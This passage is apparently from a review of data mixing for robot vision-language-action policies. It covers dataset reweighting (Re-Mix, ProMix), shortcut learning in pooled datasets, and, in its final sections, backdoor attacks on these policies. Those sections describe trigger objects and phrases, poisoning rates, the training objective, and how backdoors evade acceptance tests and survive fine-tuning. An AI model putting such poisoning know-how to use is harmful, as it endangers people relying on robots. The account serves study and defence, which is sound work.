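Practical limits also affect these choices. For their comparison, Khazatsky and colleagues reused Octo's selection but removed one dataset that made up 5% of the mix, partly because it was repetitive and partly because its files were too large for their training system to handle easily. Xing and colleagues describe a set of 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment that several models have used, so one team's choice of data can also affect other teams' policies.

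Hejna and colleagues wanted to replace this judgement with a calculation. An obvious approach would be to give more weight to the datasets with the highest loss, since the policy does worst on them. But a high loss may only mean that the demonstrations are erratic and no policy could predict them. Their method, Re-Mix, therefore compares the policy with a reference policy. Writing $L_i(\theta)$ for the average behaviour-cloning loss on source $D_i$, and $L_i(\mathrm{ref})$ for the reference policy's loss on it, the objective is

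$$
\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\mathrm{ref})\big], \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .
$$

The difference in brackets is the excess loss. The developer first trains the reference policy with each source weighted by its size, then freezes it and starts training a second policy. At every step, the method raises the weights of the sources where the second policy's loss most exceeds the reference policy's (the "max" part) and updates the second policy to reduce the weighted excess loss (the "min" part). At the end, the developer averages the weights over the run, discards the second policy and trains the final one with the averaged weights.

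*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two data sources and two policies, a reference policy and a second one. Source A is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and both policies have already reached that limit. On source B, the reference policy's loss is 0.50 and the second policy's is 0.60. Ranking the sources by loss would put all the weight on A, where neither policy can improve. The excess loss, which is the second policy's loss minus the reference policy's, is 0 on A and 0.10 on B, so using it moves the weight to B.

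But it can move too far. Each step multiplies a source's weight by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is its excess loss and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With Sima and colleagues' step size of 0.01, a constant gap of 0.10 would multiply B's weight relative to A's by 2.7 after 1,000 steps and by about 150 after 5,000. They add a term that favours an even spread. With their setting, the same gap would leave B with about 73% of the weight and A with 27%. When they removed this term, the success rate on the worst group of tasks fell from 68.5% to 48.7%.

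Hejna and colleagues ran Re-Mix on 11 of the datasets behind the RT-X models. Some of the weights changed a great deal:

| Dataset | Weighted by size | Chosen by experts | Learned by Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 kitchen data | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Berkeley UR5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
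| Five others | 6.6% | 13.6% | 6.7% |

Halving Kuka's weight seems sensible, since robots collected that data autonomously and many of their movements were poor. The large increase for Toto is harder to defend. Hejna and colleagues think Toto's unusual distribution of actions caused it, and say such an increase is not necessarily desirable. The increase could also strengthen the effect of bad data. If 1% of the episodes in a dataset like Toto were poisoned, this reweighting would raise the poisoned share of the whole mixture from about 0.03% to 0.16%, without the attacker adding anything.

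Policies trained with the learned weights did 38% better than policies trained with weights proportional to dataset size, while those trained with the experts' weights did only 6% better. These averages come from four tasks with ten trials each. Re-Mix did especially well at flipping a bowl, possibly because the Toto dataset contains similar pouring motions, so a chance match between one dataset and one test could account for a fair amount of the gain. Using Re-Mix to weight scenes within the full Bridge dataset made no notable difference.

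The choice of weights matters more when there is less data. When the researchers cut the 11 datasets to a quarter of their original size, success rates were 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with weights by size.

Sima and colleagues repeated the comparison on 9,500 episodes in seven groups of tasks. Weighting by size gave an average success rate of 64.1%, equal weights 68.4%, expert weights 70.3% and their version of Re-Mix 74.8%. Weighting by size did badly, presumably because wiping tables made up half of the episodes. The order agrees with the earlier result, but Re-Mix's advantage over the expert weights was smaller, at 4.5 percentage points. Their own method, ProMix, reached 76.2%, which they consider within the margin of error of Re-Mix. However, ProMix uses a small network to find the weights in 11 hours of processor time, compared with 192 hours for a full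 search at the scale of a 7-billion-parameter policy.

Automatic weighting can also use provenance. In a simulated assembly task, Hejna and colleagues had 300 demonstrations from six people, whom the dataset's creators had rated as better, okay or worse operators. When the data was weighted by size, the two worst operators supplied 44% of it and the two best 23%, because slower operators produced more data. Re-Mix changed those shares to 31% and 43%. With half of the data removed, the resulting policy succeeded in 77 of 100 runs, compared with 53 for weighting by size. The researchers could reweight the data this way because the dataset recorded who had performed each demonstration.

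### Records kept by consortia and by volunteers

DROID keeps that information too. Every episode carries an identifier for the person who recorded it, so someone who finds a strange episode can look up what else that person recorded. Each episode also includes the camera calibration, the robot's joint readings, the commands in several formats and the operator's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. Crowd workers later wrote up to three instructions for each episode. The team also released about 16,000 failed attempts, marked as failures.

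LeRobot, the open-source library that Bühler and Schutera used, let many more people collect robot data. It works with cheap arms such as their SO-101, and people record with it in homes as well as laboratories. The community collection that Shukor and colleagues assembled has 10.6 million frames, about 460 per episode. Bühler and Schutera warn that contributors differ in intent as well as skill, and that nothing guarantees their integrity. They calculate that their 1% poisoning rate would mean about 230 poisoned episodes in a collection this size, but they have not tested whether the attack would still work.

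Shukor and colleagues checked the data after it had been made public, and they did not check contributors' identities. The missing instructions and inconsistent camera names suggest that many volunteers recorded much less about their episodes than DROID's operators did.

By 2026 companies held the largest collections. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are nearly 300 times DROID's 350. Sima and colleagues complain that industrial laboratories' recipes for selecting and mixing data are neither public nor reproducible. They ran their experiments on part of Open X-Embodiment, where outsiders can at least see which laboratory each dataset came from.

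## Pooled data found to teach shortcuts, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulated scene that resembled Google's kitchen. All three went to pick up a cola can instead. The spoon task comes from the Bridge data, while the cola task appears only in Google's kitchen data. The policies had apparently learned to associate tasks with the look of each laboratory's images, and they followed the scene rather than the instruction.

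Xing and colleagues doubted that more data would fix this. Open X-Embodiment has over a million episodes, while vision-language models often generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. The comparison is a little unfair, since those models usually start from image networks trained on far larger collections, but it led the team to examine the distribution of episodes instead of their number.

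### Measuring how separate the datasets are

The team examined the 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment that several models share. They took the first image of each episode and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a feature vector, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Similar images get similar vectors. For two images drawn at random from dataset $D_i$, with vectors $f$ and $g$, they defined

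$$
S_{\text{diversity}}(D_i) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{f,g\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\lVert f-g\rVert^2}\big]} .
$$

They set $t$ to 20. The exponential is then 1 for identical images, about 0.14 at a squared distance of 0.1 and practically zero at 0.5, so only very similar images count as matches. Suppose a dataset had $n$ equally common scenes, with identical images within each scene and large distances between images of different scenes. Two random images would match with probability $1/n$, and the diversity would be $n$. The diversity is therefore roughly the number of different-looking scenes in a dataset.

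Disparity uses the same similarity, but averages it over pairs of images from different datasets before inverting it. A high disparity means that few images in one dataset resemble those in another.

The robot datasets scored much lower on diversity than ordinary image collections. When the team plotted the images with similar ones close together, the robot datasets formed separate clusters, while the image collections overlapped. The robot datasets also shared few instructions. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset, and only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets (3.7%) had any task in common.

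Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation, and they also found it within single datasets. In one recorded at Berkeley with a UR5 arm, the background changed over time as people moved around the laboratory. The tasks also changed over time, so the background came to predict the task. The lighting in another dataset, Language Table, changes occasionally, but this did no harm because the tasks did not change with it.

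### How pooling ties the camera to the task

Let $u$ be something that should determine the robot's action, such as the object it has to pick up, and $v$ something that should not, such as the camera position. Xing and colleagues showed that pooling data from two laboratories can link $u$ to $v$ even if they are not linked in either laboratory's own data.

Their simplest case has two equally weighted datasets that share no objects or camera positions. Within each dataset, $u$ and $v$ are independent.

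The entropy $H$ of a factor is the average number of bits needed to identify its value. It is 0 for a factor that never varies, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Normalising it gives a number between 0, where the factors are independent, and 1, where each determines the other:

$$
\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} .
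$$

Identifying an object in the pooled data takes one bit to say which dataset it is from, plus the bits needed to pick it out within that dataset. Writing $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the factor within each dataset,

$$
H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2},
$$

and the same holds for $v$. The camera position reveals which dataset an image belongs to, and that is one bit of information about the object. It reveals nothing more, because camera and object are independent within each dataset. So $I(u,v)=1$. With $C$ for the sum of the four entropies $H(u_1)$, $H(u_2)$, $H(v_1)$ and $H(v_2)$, the result is

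$$
\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4} .
$$

If each laboratory used one object and one camera position, $C$ is 0 and the normalised mutual information is 1. A policy could then use the camera position instead of the object and make no errors in training. If each laboratory used four equally common objects and four equally common camera positions, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the normalised mutual information is 1/3.

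The mutual information is still one bit in the second case, and the camera position reveals as much about the dataset as before. But with the extra variety, the dataset accounts for a smaller share of the information the policy needs. With four objects per laboratory, a policy that ignored the instruction would choose the wrong object three times out of four, so training penalises it. A policy could still use the camera position to rule out the other laboratory's objects, which may be roughly what happened with the spoon.

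Overlap between the datasets should weaken the link further. Xing and colleagues add up the probability that each of the four distributions gives to values found in both datasets, and call the total $C_{\text{interleave}}$. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. Their bound is

$$
\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4-C_{\text{interleave}}}{C+4-C_{\text{interleave}}} .
$$

With $C = 8$, the bound is 1/3 if the distributions don't overlap, 0.2 if half of every distribution lies on shared values ($C_{\text{interleave}} = 2$), and 0 if they overlap completely.

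However, the proof only works if the shared values are equally common in both datasets, a condition the paper does not state. Suppose two laboratories use the same two objects and the same two camera positions. One uses the first object in 90% of its recordings and the first camera position in 90%, chosen independently. The other uses each in only 10%, also independently. The overlap is complete, so the bound is 0, but the true value is 0.32. A few recordings from the other laboratory's camera position would therefore not be enough to break the link between object and camera position.

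The other assumptions are also rough. Xing and colleagues consider independence within each dataset approximately valid, but the Berkeley data violates it, and the datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ enormously in size. The formula is best used to identify which changes help, and it can't predict how strong the shortcut is in a real collection.

It also doesn't explain why the policies followed the picture when the instruction would have served just as well. The team's explanation is that images from different laboratories differ much more than their instructions, most of which are to pick up or open something. In a simple linear model that starts from zero, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's covariance with the action. Doubling the gap between the datasets' images roughly doubles that covariance, so the model learns the visual difference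 first. A pretrained VLA is very different from a linear model, but the explanation is consistent with the cola can case.

### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. The ten tasks they used all required the robot to put a bowl on a red plate, but differed in where the bowl started and how the instruction described that place. The team built two datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles. They then tested the policies with the bowl positions from one dataset and the camera angles from the other.

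Xing and colleagues trained two policies from scratch and fine-tuned π0, a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets. When the camera angles within each dataset were narrow and the two ranges far apart, the policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped combinations. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance, though the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one. π0 followed the same pattern, so its pretraining had not prevented the problem. One of the policies trained from scratch took no instructions, and more bowl positions did not stop it from relying on the shortcut. Xing and colleagues suspect that without language it could not tell which part of the image mattered. They searched for settings where each policy's behaviour changed, so the results show that the effect exists but give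 little indication of how often it occurs.

More variety can also make performance worse. The team increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, which split the two datasets into ten, each with one task and one view. Success on the swapped combinations fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small VLA. Asking contributors for "more variety" can create the same problem, because a home worker who films each chore in a different room also ties each task to one setting.

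For the test on a real arm, the team recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations, then swapped the cameras. People watched the videos and scored each run 1 if the robot clearly did the other task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

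| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate on swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues call the demonstrations with the third object a bridge, a term unrelated to the dataset of that name. The training data still had no demonstrations of the tissue-bag task from the right-hand camera or of the snack-bag task from the left-hand one. Training on one object filmed with both cameras was enough for the policy to stop using the camera view to choose the task. A laboratory could use the same approach to connect two existing datasets without recording every missing combination.

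An image model made the synthetic views by redrawing each picture as if from the other camera. These views supplied the missing combinations but helped less than the third object did. With ten trials per condition, the difference between 0.55 and 0.75 could easily be chance, but the rise from 0.2 to 0.75 is less likely to be. In a separate experiment, digitally swapping objects between scenes also reduced reliance on the shortcut.

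### Pooling still helps current models

Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same fragmentation can harm generalisation. As support, they say that leading policies such as π0.5 largely avoid Open X-Embodiment. They also cite the weights that Re-Mix learned, such as the increased weight for Toto, though Re-Mix's developers attribute that increase to Toto's unusual actions.

The point about π0.5 is only partly right. According to *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence included Open X-Embodiment in pretraining, along with its own laboratory recordings from several kinds of robot, but dropped both for the final stage of training, which concentrated on homes. The model controls two-armed wheeled robots, and only about 400 hours of its data came from robots like that, recorded in about 100 homes.

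The developers removed parts of the mixture to see what each contributed, then tested each resulting policy ten times per chore in mock homes that were not in the training data. Removing either the laboratory data or the recordings of fixed arms in homes significantly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it further. Removing the web data made no clear difference to performance on the chores, but it made the robot much worse at picking out kinds of object it had not trained on.

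Another experiment varied the number of locations in the wheeled-robot data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations, and at 104 it was about as good as that of a policy trained on data from the test homes. But policies trained only on the wheeled-robot data, without the rest of the mixture, did significantly worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

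This agrees with the formula more than it may seem to, because recording the same chores in a hundred homes varies the background without tying it to the task. The laboratory data is closer to what Xing and colleagues warn about, but it also helped, which does not follow from their argument. One possible reason is that the final stage left out the laboratory data, so the policy could keep what it had learned about movement and lose some of the links between scenes and tasks.

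A much larger study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The team compared 89 policies at the Toyota Research Institute over 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real runs. They started with 523 hours of data from their own two-armed robot and added other kinds of data one at a time. Adding a 1,150-hour selection from Open X-Embodiment made the policies better at unseen tasks, following instructions and coping with changed lighting, textures and cameras. The gains were largest when the team used this data only in the first of two training phases, as Physical Intelligence had done with its laboratory data. None of the additions made a significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions.

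An older comparison also favours pooling. *OpenVLA* (2024) found that a version of its model trained only on the Bridge data generalised worse in every category tested than the version trained on the Open X-Embodiment mixture.

Lin and colleagues found that human video helped only in some forms. Policies improved when trained on a language model's descriptions of what people's hands were doing in the videos. Converting the videos into "latent actions", codes for movement that a network infers from successive frames, helped when there was little data from the robot itself, but the benefit faded as that data grew. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cites work in which human demonstrations brought larger gains after broad robot pretraining.

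### The shortcuts remain

A policy's average performance can improve while it still relies on shortcuts. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA trained on simulated humanoid data with the instructions hidden. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The scene nearly always showed what the robot had to do, so success on the benchmark was weak evidence that a policy was following instructions.

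*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) explains the problem with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$,

$$
P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o) .
$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If a scene appeared with only one task in training, the first factor is close to 1 for that task's actions and close to 0 for all others. The second factor has to outweigh that difference for the robot to follow an instruction for a different task.

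Policies can also make the opposite mistake, letting the instruction override what the cameras show. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a coffee-making test paired colours and positions in combinations new to the models. The word "red" sometimes triggered a learned downward movement, wherever the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise describes instructions that trigger a familiar movement despite what the cameras show. Making policies rely more on language would not fix these cases and could make them worse.

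Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) report in *PerturBot* that a robot may lift its gripper even after closing it on nothing, because lifting followed closing in the demonstrations. This failure involves neither the background nor the words. They also report that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation.

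### Mixtures that made robots worse

In several studies, the extra data made performance worse. *HEX* (2026) describes a policy for humanoid robots that succeeded 53.3% of the time when trained from scratch but never succeeded after pretraining on only 10–20% of a mixture of data from different robots. The developers suggest that the small sample biased what the policy learned about how robots move, and that fine-tuning could not correct this. When they compared mixtures, one that balanced quality and variety gave a success rate of 86.7%. The samples may have been small, since 53.3% and 86.7% match 8 and 13 successes in 15 runs, but a fall from about half to zero is still large.

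Pooling data from different robots can hurt performance when many of the demonstrations are poor. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that training on many walking robots together worked as well as training on each alone when the data came from experts. When much of the data was poor, pooling seemed to help four-legged robots, which supplied most of it, but two-legged robots did much worse than with their own data alone. This drop did not occur when each robot trained separately on the poor data. *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (2026) also cites a controlled study of VLAs in which naive mixtures lowered performance.

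Training on more varied robot arms may add little. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, fine-tuned π0.5 for a new robot with 50 demonstrations from that robot and additional data from others. More varied camera views and scenes raised success by 17% on average, but more varied arms and grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%. Pairing helped across grippers. In paired data, two robots perform the same task in the same scene, and software aligns the two recordings in time. This extends the idea of bridge data from cameras to bodies. On real robots, adding such pairs to data from Open X-Embodiment raised success by an average of 22.5% according to the abstract and 25% according to the results section. Policies fine-tuned with the Bridge dataset but no pairs failed every time on two of its tasks, while adding pairs raised success to as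 much as 75%.

Yang and colleagues ran their real-world tests in only two buildings, and their result may be specific to hands. For walking, *Intelligence Across Embodiments* cites evidence that adding data from new robot bodies helped more than adding data from the same ones.

Synthetic data is a cheaper source of variety, but a dataset can contain too much of it. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated altered copies of the videos from 200 real episodes, changing the background or lighting consistently across all cameras while keeping the robot's movements the same. They then fine-tuned π0 on different proportions of real and synthetic data and compared its predicted actions for folding cloth with the recorded ones.

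The error on unfamiliar-looking video was 0.0700 with no synthetic data. It fell to 0.0010 with one or two synthetic episodes per real one, jumped to 0.0242 with three and fell again to 0.0015 with four. The added variety slightly raised the error on familiar video, from 0.0021 to 0.0036 with one synthetic episode per real one. Tong and colleagues treat the jump at three as a point where the mixture stops being coherent. An unlucky training run could also explain it, since the jump nearly disappears at the next ratio.

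They propose to find a good ratio before training by computing a signal-to-noise score from the images' features. The score is the features' average along the direction in which they vary most, divided by their spread along that direction. It was lowest at the ratio where the error jumped, but its correlation with their measure of robustness across all six mixtures works out to only about 0.14, or 0.62 without the mixture that has no synthetic data.

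The tests on a real two-armed robot had clearer results. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, first with real data only and then with the chosen mixture:

| Policy and task | Familiar setting | New lighting | Distracting objects | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| π0, folding clothes | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
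| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

These tests compare the chosen mixture with no synthetic data. They are good evidence that varying the backgrounds helps, but they don't show that the exact proportion of synthetic data matters on a working robot.

### Why a shortcut is a security weakness

The researchers changed backgrounds and cameras to test how well policies generalise. An attacker can make the same changes to cause a robot to fail. The attacker needs only some control over what the robot sees or, for shortcuts in language, how an instruction is worded, and does not need access to the training data, the checkpoint or the robot's software.

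A small change appears to be enough to stop a robot from working. In the last row of the table, a new background alone cut the success rate from 11 of 20 runs to none. Making the robot do something else is harder, but in the test with the two bags, the camera position often led it to the bag that nobody had asked for. Liu and colleagues report that an object held near the wrist camera can replace the target named in the instruction, and a visitor standing next to the robot could do this.

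An attacker who plants a backdoor has more control than one who exploits a shortcut, because they choose both the trigger and the action. Someone exploiting a shortcut has to discover which feature the policy relies on, and can only set off behaviour that the training data already taught. Public datasets make this search easier, since anyone can check which backgrounds appear with which tasks, but it may still be difficult for large models. Xing and colleagues say they could not identify the specific correlations used by policies trained on all of Open X-Embodiment. None of these studies measured how well a deliberate attack would work on a robot in use.

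Shortcuts in pooled data come from combinations of conditions that nobody recorded, so they can arise even when every contributor is honest and every episode is accurate. Checking the data's provenance would therefore not reveal them, and deleting suspicious episodes would not remove them. Before deploying the robot, a developer can look for shortcuts by changing the camera, table, lighting and wording one at a time. Where the policy fails, the developer can record bridge data to supply the missing combinations.

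## Backdoors in vision-language-action models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several research groups planted backdoors in VLAs to see how well they work.

### The two parts of the objective

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, describe training a backdoored policy as learning two jobs at once. The policy learns the normal tasks from clean demonstrations $D_c$, and it learns the attacker's actions from poisoned demonstrations $D_b$, which contain the trigger. Writing $x$ for the camera images and instruction together, and $\alpha$ for the poisoning rate, training on the pooled data minimises

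$$
L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D_c}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D_b}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big].
$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second ties the trigger to different behaviour. Both are ordinary behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues leave out the weights on the two terms, but a developer who pools the files applies them automatically.

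The two terms in the loss barely conflict, because the policy can use the trigger to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 4%, ignoring the trigger and giving the attacker's actions a probability of 0.01 would add about 0.18 to the loss. Training therefore favours a policy that responds to the trigger, even though 96% of the data doesn't contain it.

A customer's acceptance test measures only the first term. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears by chance in one in a thousand test scenes. A customer who runs 200 trials has an 82% chance of never seeing it. If it did appear once, the resulting failure would be hard to distinguish from the roughly ten expected from a policy with a 95% success rate.

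### Who can plant a backdoor

How well a backdoor works depends heavily on what the attacker controls. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who trains a VLA for a customer, much like the attacker in Gu and colleagues' work on traffic signs. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a general checkpoint and then cannot control what users do with it. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) targets robots that get their plans from a language model. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of existing attacks and added their own, BackdoorVLA, which works through poisoned demonstrations.

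| Work | What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | The data, loss and training procedure | The network's design, the customer's deployment |
| Zhou and colleagues | All the weights of the published checkpoint | The user's data and fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues (BackdoorVLA) | The poisoned demonstrations and, in the experiments, the length of training | The form of the loss |
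| Al Nahian and colleagues | The data for adapting the planner, or the adaptation itself | The central language model, the robot's hardware |

BackdoorVLA comes closest to testing an attacker who can only contribute data, but Li and colleagues also chose the number of training steps, which such an attacker could not control. They made that choice partly because the attack's success rose during training and later declined.

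*State Backdoor* (2026) criticises existing backdoor attacks on VLAs for assuming access to the training pipeline and using only synthetic poisoned data. This description fits BadVLA, but Li and colleagues did record physical demonstrations for part of their work.

### BadVLA makes the robot fail

*BadVLA* makes a robot's actions go wrong when a trigger appears, but the attacker doesn't choose what the robot does instead. The training first changes the part of the network that processes images, so that adding the trigger to an image greatly changes its internal representation. The rest of the network then trains only on clean images, so it has no useful response to the altered representation.

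The attack reduced the cosine similarity between the representations of an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When the trigger is present, the arm still starts out normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp. An onlooker could easily mistake this for an ordinary failure.

The attack was tested only in simulation. One set of tests used variants of OpenVLA on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with a patch of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. The attacked models succeeded in 93.3% to 100% of runs without the trigger, about the same as unattacked models, but in at most 5% with it, and usually in none. An attacked version of SpatialVLA, another open model, succeeded in 70% of runs on each of three tasks without the trigger and in none with it. The unattacked SpatialVLA had succeeded in 80% of runs on one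 of those tasks.

The paper's headline figure, an attack success rate of nearly 97%, is not the share of runs in which the attack worked. It combines the damage done by the trigger with the normal performance that remains. If $S$ is the attacked model's success rate at its task and $\hat{S}$ the unattacked model's, then

$$
\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{clean}}}\right).
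$$

In one test with a red stick as the trigger, the attacked model succeeded 93.3% of the time without the trigger and 5% with it, while the unattacked model succeeded 96.7% of the time in both conditions. Relative to the unattacked model, the attacked model's success rate fell by a factor of 0.948 (94.8%) with the trigger, and it kept 0.965 (96.5%) of its success rate without it. Multiplying the two factors gives an attack success rate of 91.5%.

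Li and colleagues later ran BadVLA on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes actions differently. They measured the attack's success only by how often the robot failed, and the average failure rates were 98% to 100%. They note that this measure overstates the attack's success on a model that often fails anyway.

BadVLA also tests a simpler attack that pairs the trigger with random actions in part of the training data. The resulting models never completed a task, even without the trigger. The paper takes this as evidence that ordinary data poisoning does not suit VLAs. Li and colleagues' results contradict that, so the failure probably came from how the comparison was set up.

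### BackdoorVLA makes the robot do another task

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something in particular, since nearly any wrong movement is enough. BackdoorVLA aims to make the robot perform a whole sequence of actions that the attacker has chosen, such as picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, and replacing the recorded actions with those of the attacker's task.

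A run counts as a successful attack only if the robot carries out the complete sequence. Li and colleagues used the same four groups of LIBERO tasks in simulation. The last column below gives the results for LIBERO-10, a varied group with few demonstrations per task.

| Model | Clean performance | Chosen sequence carried out | The same, LIBERO-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 87.6% | 75.4% | 19.2% |
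| SpatialVLA, simulated | 61.0% | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| π0-fast, simulated | 75.5% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| π0-fast, Franka arm | 60% | 50% | n/a |

The simulated figure for π0-fast is a little uncertain, because the paper gives 43% in its introduction and in a comparison of poisoning rates.

SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger, so it was unlikely to do much better at the attacker's task with it. Poor general performance doesn't explain OpenVLA's result, because OpenVLA completed 76.6% of those tasks without the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that there were too few poisoned episodes to cover the variation between tasks. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% lifted OpenVLA's result on LIBERO-10 from 19.2% to 49.4%, but its average over all four task groups stayed at about 75%. A poisoning rate of only 2% still produced an average of 61%.

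The phrase mattered more than the object. The average over the three models was 66.7% with only a phrase as the trigger, 46.2% with only an object, and 58.4% with both. This helps developers a little, because they can search instructions for an odd phrase far more quickly than they can look through hours of video for an odd object.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues trained two backdoored versions of π0-fast and ran them on a Franka arm. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained the trigger phrase, one version was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin and the other to put it on the plate. On average, they did so in half of the runs.

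BackdoorVLA scored about the same in simulation and on the real arm, perhaps because the physical tasks were few and simple, although Li and colleagues describe their real-world results as lower. Their description does fit TabVLA, another attack they tested, which makes the gripper open. On π0-fast, TabVLA scored 94% in simulation, where the trigger was a red dot in the image, and 20% on the real arm, where it was a blue cube. BackdoorVLA's clean performance of 60% is a practical obstacle for the attacker, because a buyer might well reject a robot that fails to put a cup on a plate two times in five.

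### Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning?

A backdoored checkpoint endangers only the people who use it unchanged if fine-tuning removes the backdoor. But a backdoor that survives fine-tuning can reach robots in many places, even when their owners all used clean data. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor still did harm after they retrained a network on another country's traffic signs.

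*BadVLA* reports that its backdoor, planted during training on one group of LIBERO tasks, also survives fine-tuning on a different group. Across the 12 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged about 93%.

Zhou and colleagues got a very different result with the same attack. They planted backdoors in general checkpoints, fine-tuned the checkpoints on clean data as a user would, and tested what was left. They also tested an attack of their own, which they had designed to last. The figures use BadVLA's combined measure:

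| Model and test, after clean fine-tuning | *BadVLA* | Zhou and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated WidowX arm | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA relies on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, which would explain the gap. The two tests may also have differed in how much of the network the later training could change. Each team chose the conditions for testing its own attack, and Zhou and colleagues had an interest in BadVLA doing badly, so it remains unclear how well BadVLA survives later training.

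After fine-tuning, OpenVLA models backdoored with Zhou and colleagues' attack succeeded in 92% to 98% of LIBERO runs without the trigger and in no more than 5.4% with it. A user who tested such a model without the trigger would see nothing wrong. Not all backdoors survive fine-tuning this well. One modelled on Gu and colleagues' method scored only 7.8% after fine-tuning, and a version of Zhou and colleagues' attack without the feature designed to make it last scored 42.2%.

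The 79.8% figure on the real arm is less alarming than it sounds. The unattacked model completed only 29.3% of its tasks, which included knocking over an object and covering one with a towel. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger, a blue mug, and about 5% with it. The trigger caused roughly 23 additional failures per 100 runs, and most of the other runs would have failed without it.

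These tests also counted only failures. Zhou and colleagues had trained the model to make particular movements in response to the trigger, but fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's path, so a robot could fail without moving as the attacker intended.

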